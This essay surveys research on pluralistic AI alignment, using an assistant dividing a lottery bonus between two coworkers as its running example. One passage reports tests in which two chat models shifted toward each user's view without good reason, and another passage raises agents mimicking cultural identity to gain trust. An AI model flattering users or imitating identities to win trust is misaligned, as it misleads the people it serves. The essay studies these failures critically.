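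The case for adapting to local norms starts from the lack of a moral code that all cultures accept. From this, Oliveira and colleagues infer that an AI system should learn as children do, by watching the people around it. A system that keeps watching could also follow a culture as it changes. A system that doesn't adapt still favors some people's norms. For example, an assistant that always splits lottery money equally applies Ingrid's norm to Wei. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that many language models lean towards the views of wealthy, liberal, White American men.

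The comparison with children has limited value. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that children also pick up racial biases by watching adults. Children also grow up to reject some of what they learned, which a system built only to match observed behaviour cannot do.

### From what people do to what they endorse

Before treating a record of behaviour as a rule worth following, a developer has to show that people endorse what they do, and then that they are right to endorse it. People may not endorse a common practice such as *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services in parts of the Middle East. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job this way was common. An agent trained on hiring records there would learn to favour relatives, but people may use connections because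 nothing else works, and resent having to.

Kazeev and Phan count the practice among values that majorities hold, but the figure doesn't show that. They also give more relevant evidence that fewer than half of the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026), which proposes a formal framework for governing AI, treats following a norm and endorsing it as separate properties of an agent. The distinction also matters for Wei, because Chinese spectators may have left lottery winnings alone only out of reluctance to interfere.

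A developer can take the first step by asking people what they approve of, as Krupka and Weber did. The second step is harder, because facts about what people do or want don't by themselves establish what they ought to do. A whole community can approve of something unjust, and for this reason Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) object to agents that learn ethics from existing behaviour or preferences in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*.

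Their remedy is to add the philosopher John Rawls's principle that the worst-off person should be made as well off as possible. They tested it on simulated agents that gather berries and can throw them to each other. An agent gains a reward of 0.4 when it improves the worst-off agent's position, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. A pattern of behaviour counts as a norm once 90% of the agents adopt it. Groups with this extra reward developed norms that left the worst-off agent better off than in groups without it, and total welfare was also higher.

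The first result is close to what the reward was designed to produce. The gain in total welfare is more informative, though it comes from a world with four agents and one kind of food. Woodgate and colleagues avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is" by building in a principle from Rawls, so someone who rejects Rawls has no reason to accept the resulting norms.

### Prejudice and the rules that filter it

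If managers in a company give women smaller bonuses, an assistant that learns from their decisions will do the same. Oliveira and colleagues reply that developers can monitor what the system learns from and what it does, and block anything discriminatory, illegal, or contrary to the principles of the society where it operates.

This is sensible, but it brings back the written rules that learning was supposed to replace. A filter might remove every record in which a manager gave a woman less because of her sex. Whoever writes the filter must also decide whether to remove the records of a manager who gives part-time staff less, if most part-time staff are women. Countries answer that question differently.

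Kazeev and Phan think developers should make that choice openly. They propose a fixed "floor" for all AI systems. Each system should aim to be competent, and must be accurate, honest and lawful in doing so. Above the floor, it should adapt to differences in form, such as language and etiquette, and to real disagreements about values, such as how much people should rely on their families in old age. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement of universal limits at the bottom, local norms above them and personal preferences on top.

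They argue that a system that follows local majorities will endorse serious harm unless it is also held to a minimum standard. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries a majority do. They also argue that a model that represents every group's view of outsiders or of women's roles offers a choice of biases rather than removing bias.

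Critics object that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan admit that it comes from a tradition, but reply that each part is judged by a standard other than popularity. For example, whether a statement is accurate depends on the facts, and whether advice was competent depends on its results.

That reply works better for accuracy than for fairness. Imagine a country with no law on equal pay, where a company publishes a rule that women receive half the bonus men do. An assistant could apply the rule accurately, honestly and legally. It would fail the test of competence only if the rule conflicted with the user's goal, and Kazeev and Phan let the user set the goal. They could answer that lawfulness requires impersonal rules and that a rule about sex is not impersonal, but that answer would rely on a moral view about which differences between people matter. A minimum standard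 that forbids discrimination depends on such a view, and no outside benchmark supplies it.

The floor also doesn't settle Ingrid and Wei's case, because letting Wei keep the money and splitting it are both legal, and the assistant can be honest about either.

### Members who disagree with their group

About 71% of people in China would accept an inequality caused by luck, but 29% would not. If Wei is in that minority, an assistant that gives him the whole bonus out of respect for his culture misjudges him. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad group labels can stereotype people in this way. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly criticizes training on average preferences because it obscures legitimate differences, but notes that developers could combine people's feedback in ways that preserve minority views.

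Sorensen and colleagues describe one method in which a developer models each member of a "jury" separately, then combines their ratings with a formula that can give more or less weight to the unhappiest member. Suppose ten employees rate two policies for dividing bonuses. Eight give policy A a 9 and two give it a 1, while all ten give policy B a 7.

| How the ratings combine | Policy A | Policy B |
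| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 7.4 | 7 |
| Geometric mean, which low ratings pull down more | 5.8 | 7 |
| Lowest rating only | 1 | 7 |

Policy A wins only under the ordinary average. Each formula has a fault. Sorensen and colleagues note that majority rule can let the majority oppress minorities and that adding up ratings gives fanatics too much influence. Counting only the lowest rating lets one person block anything by rating it zero.

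*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes sometimes giving more weight to the people a decision affects most. If most of the people who label training data don't notice a certain kind of insult, a system trained on their majority vote will learn that it is harmless. The targets of the insult know more about the harm it does, so there is a factual reason to listen to them as well as a moral one.

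### Imitation as a way to gain trust

A system that can learn a culture's manners can use them to seem like a member. Oliveira and colleagues worry that someone could build an agent that mimics a person's cultural identity to win their trust, and do this to millions of people at once. They call for research on when such mimicry is harmful and for safeguards, which they don't specify.

The honesty requirement in Kazeev and Phan's floor gives part of an answer. An assistant can tell Wei that many people in China would let the winner keep the money, which is true and may be useful to him. But if it says "we let the winner keep it", it falsely claims to be one of them. Subtler imitation, such as copying an accent, is harder to rule out because it involves no false statement. A reasonable test would be whether the person would trust the assistant less if they learned why it speaks that way.

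### Pluralistic alignment

Sorensen and colleagues defend pluralism, the view that AI systems should represent a range of human values instead of one average. They distinguish three versions, which would treat the bonus differently.

An *Overton* pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The assistant would explain the case for an equal split and the case for letting the draw stand. This helps Ingrid and Wei think, but the company still has to choose how to pay out the money.

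A *steerable* model adopts whichever perspective the user selects. This works well for a person writing a speech, but badly when two people select different perspectives for the same decision.

A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. In the 60-country spectator survey, a little over 60% of people rejected inequality that came from luck. A model that matched them would split the bonus in about 60 of every 100 such cases and leave it with the winner in the rest, so Ingrid's $500 would depend on a second lottery. Sorensen and colleagues recommend such models for tasks like simulating a population, but say they are a poor fit where a system must behave predictably.

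They also found that standard training on human preferences makes models worse at matching the distribution of people's answers. They measured the distance between models' answers and survey answers from several countries, where 0 means the two distributions are identical. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.40 before this training to 0.55 afterwards. Nearly all the models they tested showed the same pattern.

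All three versions need someone to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives are acceptable or which population counts. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and present their work as a way to make these choices explicit rather than to settle them.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) describes a failure that none of the three versions would detect. Suppose Ingrid and Wei each consult the assistant in private. It tells Ingrid that she has a fair claim to half, and Wei that the money is his. Together, its answers represent both views perfectly, but each person has heard only agreement, and they will be further apart when they next meet. In small tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions, both models moved towards the user's view and scored poorly on whether they had a good reason to.

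Vishwarupe and colleagues want assistants to mention serious disagreement and to change position only in response to reasons, not because a user insists. Here, an assistant would tell Wei that his colleague may see the draw differently and explain why. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that people will also disagree about what counts as a good reason.

### Standards negotiated for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should treat preferences as evidence about what matters, not as its target, whether they are one user's or everybody's combined. People form preferences from their values, the norms around them and the options they have, so someone who has lived with unfair treatment may come to prefer less than she is due.

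They argue that current training methods already work this way, whatever developers call them. When a company asks people to compare two answers, it usually asks which is more helpful or less harmful. The people are judging how well each answer meets a standard for assistants, and may not want either answer for themselves.

They propose aligning each system with standards that suit its job, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards. For the bonus, the developer would then ask what an office assistant may do with money that the company has awarded by a known procedure, rather than what most Norwegians or Chinese people would do. Staff might agree that the assistant should never reopen a draw, or that it should do so only if both people ask.

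When people can't agree on a norm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems can follow rules those people would have agreed to, and that often each side can use its own system. For example, two people with different ideas about tidy prose can have two writing assistants. But separate assistants would not settle how to divide a single bonus, because they would reproduce the disagreement.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) supports the proposal, adopting standards for each role and asking how communities with different ideas of a good life can themselves shape the models that serve them. Kazeev and Phan share the objection to preferences but distrust the remedy, because people with unjust values can negotiate an unjust standard, which then looks more legitimate because it was negotiated. A further worry is that an agreement may mostly reflect who had more power, as when a company negotiates with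 office staff it can dismiss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that fair standards need fair bargaining conditions, which no developer can supply alone.

### How people think a helper should choose

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people directly what a helper should do when two people want different things. Participants imagined a hotel manager who can serve only one drink to two guests. They saw how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, and chose which drink to serve. The table shows an example in which four possible rules lead to four different drinks.

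| Drink | Enjoyment of the less happy guest | Enjoyment of the happier guest | Rule that selects it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Make the guests as equal as possible |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | Do the best for the worse-off guest |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | Maximise the total |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | Make one guest as happy as possible |

Each participant made 20 such choices, and Gates and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to infer which rule best fitted each person's choices. Helping the worse-off guest was the best fit for 83% of participants when the manager was human and 63% when it was a robot. That difference could easily be chance, since each version had only about 35 participants.

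In another version, participants had to imagine being one of the guests without knowing which. The worse-off rule was now the best fit for only 48% of them, and the rule of making one guest as happy as possible was the best fit for 27%. Their explanations suggest that many treated the choice as a gamble for themselves rather than a duty to two strangers.

When the manager served two or three drinks in a row, participants seemed to keep a running total. They let a guest do badly in one round and made up for it in another. An assistant that followed their example would check whether Ingrid won last year's bonus and kept it.

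The worse-off rule, applied to this year's bonus alone, gives Wei and Ingrid $500 each. But nobody owned the drinks beforehand. Gates and colleagues deliberately left out need, merit and past dealings, so their results can't show whether winning a draw gives Wei a claim, which is what he and Ingrid disagree about. All the participants were in the United States. Gates and colleagues also say it isn't clear that a decision-maker should automatically copy people's intuitions.

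### Ways to divide the bonus

| Approach | Wei receives | Ingrid receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the majority across the 60 countries | $500 | $500 |
| Follow the majority in China | $1,000 | $0 |
| Follow each person's own norm | $1,000 | $500, which makes $1,500 in all |
| Split the difference | $750 | $250 |
| Ask them | Whatever they agree on | Whatever they agree on |
| Use a procedure both accept | Depends on the procedure | Depends on the procedure |

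Following the majority gives a definite answer, but only after someone has picked the population, and that choice decides the case.

Ingrid and Wei can't each receive what their own norm prescribes, because the two amounts total $1,500 and the bonus is only $1,000. Had Ingrid won, she would have received $500 under her norm and Wei nothing under his, leaving $500 unclaimed. Personal norms work for decisions that affect one person, but dividing this bonus affects both.

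Splitting the difference looks fair and is easy to compute, but it rewards exaggeration. If Ingrid said that a lucky winner should give everything away, the midpoint would move from $250 to $500 in her favour, while Wei, who already claims the whole sum, could not exaggerate in return. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, raises a deeper objection. If respect for a fair draw and concern for equality have no common measure, then no weights for them are correct, including equal ones. The $750 split may still be a decent compromise, but the assistant shouldn't present it as what fairness requires.

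If the assistant asks them, it may learn that Wei would like to share. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a method that collects users' arguments along with their preferences, and uses both to choose an option when the preferences conflict. Ingrid's arguments might show that she cares less about the money than about having done most of the work. The dispute would then be about merit rather than luck. But if they still disagree, the assistant needs a rule for what to do next. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that without an explicit rule, a model may favour whoever writes more assertively.

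Even if Ingrid and Wei disagree about what is fair, a procedure they both accept can succeed, because they only have to agree on how to decide. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop this idea, arguing that a system should ideally do what the people affected would agree to in a fair negotiation. Since negotiating takes time, the system can instead simulate the negotiation or apply a rule that earlier negotiations produced. It should choose the method whose likely benefit best justifies the time and effort it takes. A stored rule is good enough when a $20 gift card is at stake, but it is probably worth getting Ingrid and Wei to talk when the stakes are $1,000 and a working relationship.

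To measure how good an agreement is, Levine and colleagues suggest multiplying together what each person gains compared with having no agreement. The best agreement has the largest product. If the company would cancel the bonus unless Ingrid and Wei agreed, and each cared only about money, the product would be

Wei's share × (1,000 − Wei's share)

which is largest at $500 each. If the company would instead pay Wei $600 and cancel the rest, the best agreement would give him $800. And if he would simply keep the $1,000, no division makes both of them better off, so he keeps it all. The formula needs to know who is entitled to what before any agreement, and Ingrid and Wei disagree about exactly that.

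They would have had less to disagree about before the draw, when each had the same chance of winning. If both disliked risk, both would have preferred a guaranteed $500 to a 50% chance of $1,000, whatever their views on luck. If both liked a gamble, as some of Gates and colleagues' participants seemed to, they could have agreed that the winner keeps everything. Either way, the assistant would have had a rule that both accepted before knowing whom it would favour.

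After the draw, the best the assistant can do is propose a procedure, such as letting a colleague they both trust decide, or tossing a coin between an equal split and leaving the money with Wei. The coin gives Wei $750 on average, the same as splitting the difference, but whichever way it lands, either he or Ingrid will consider the result fair. Wei can still refuse, and since the bonus is already in his name, he would keep all of it. The company could avoid this next year by having the assistant ask every team how it wants to treat the bonus before anyone draws a name.
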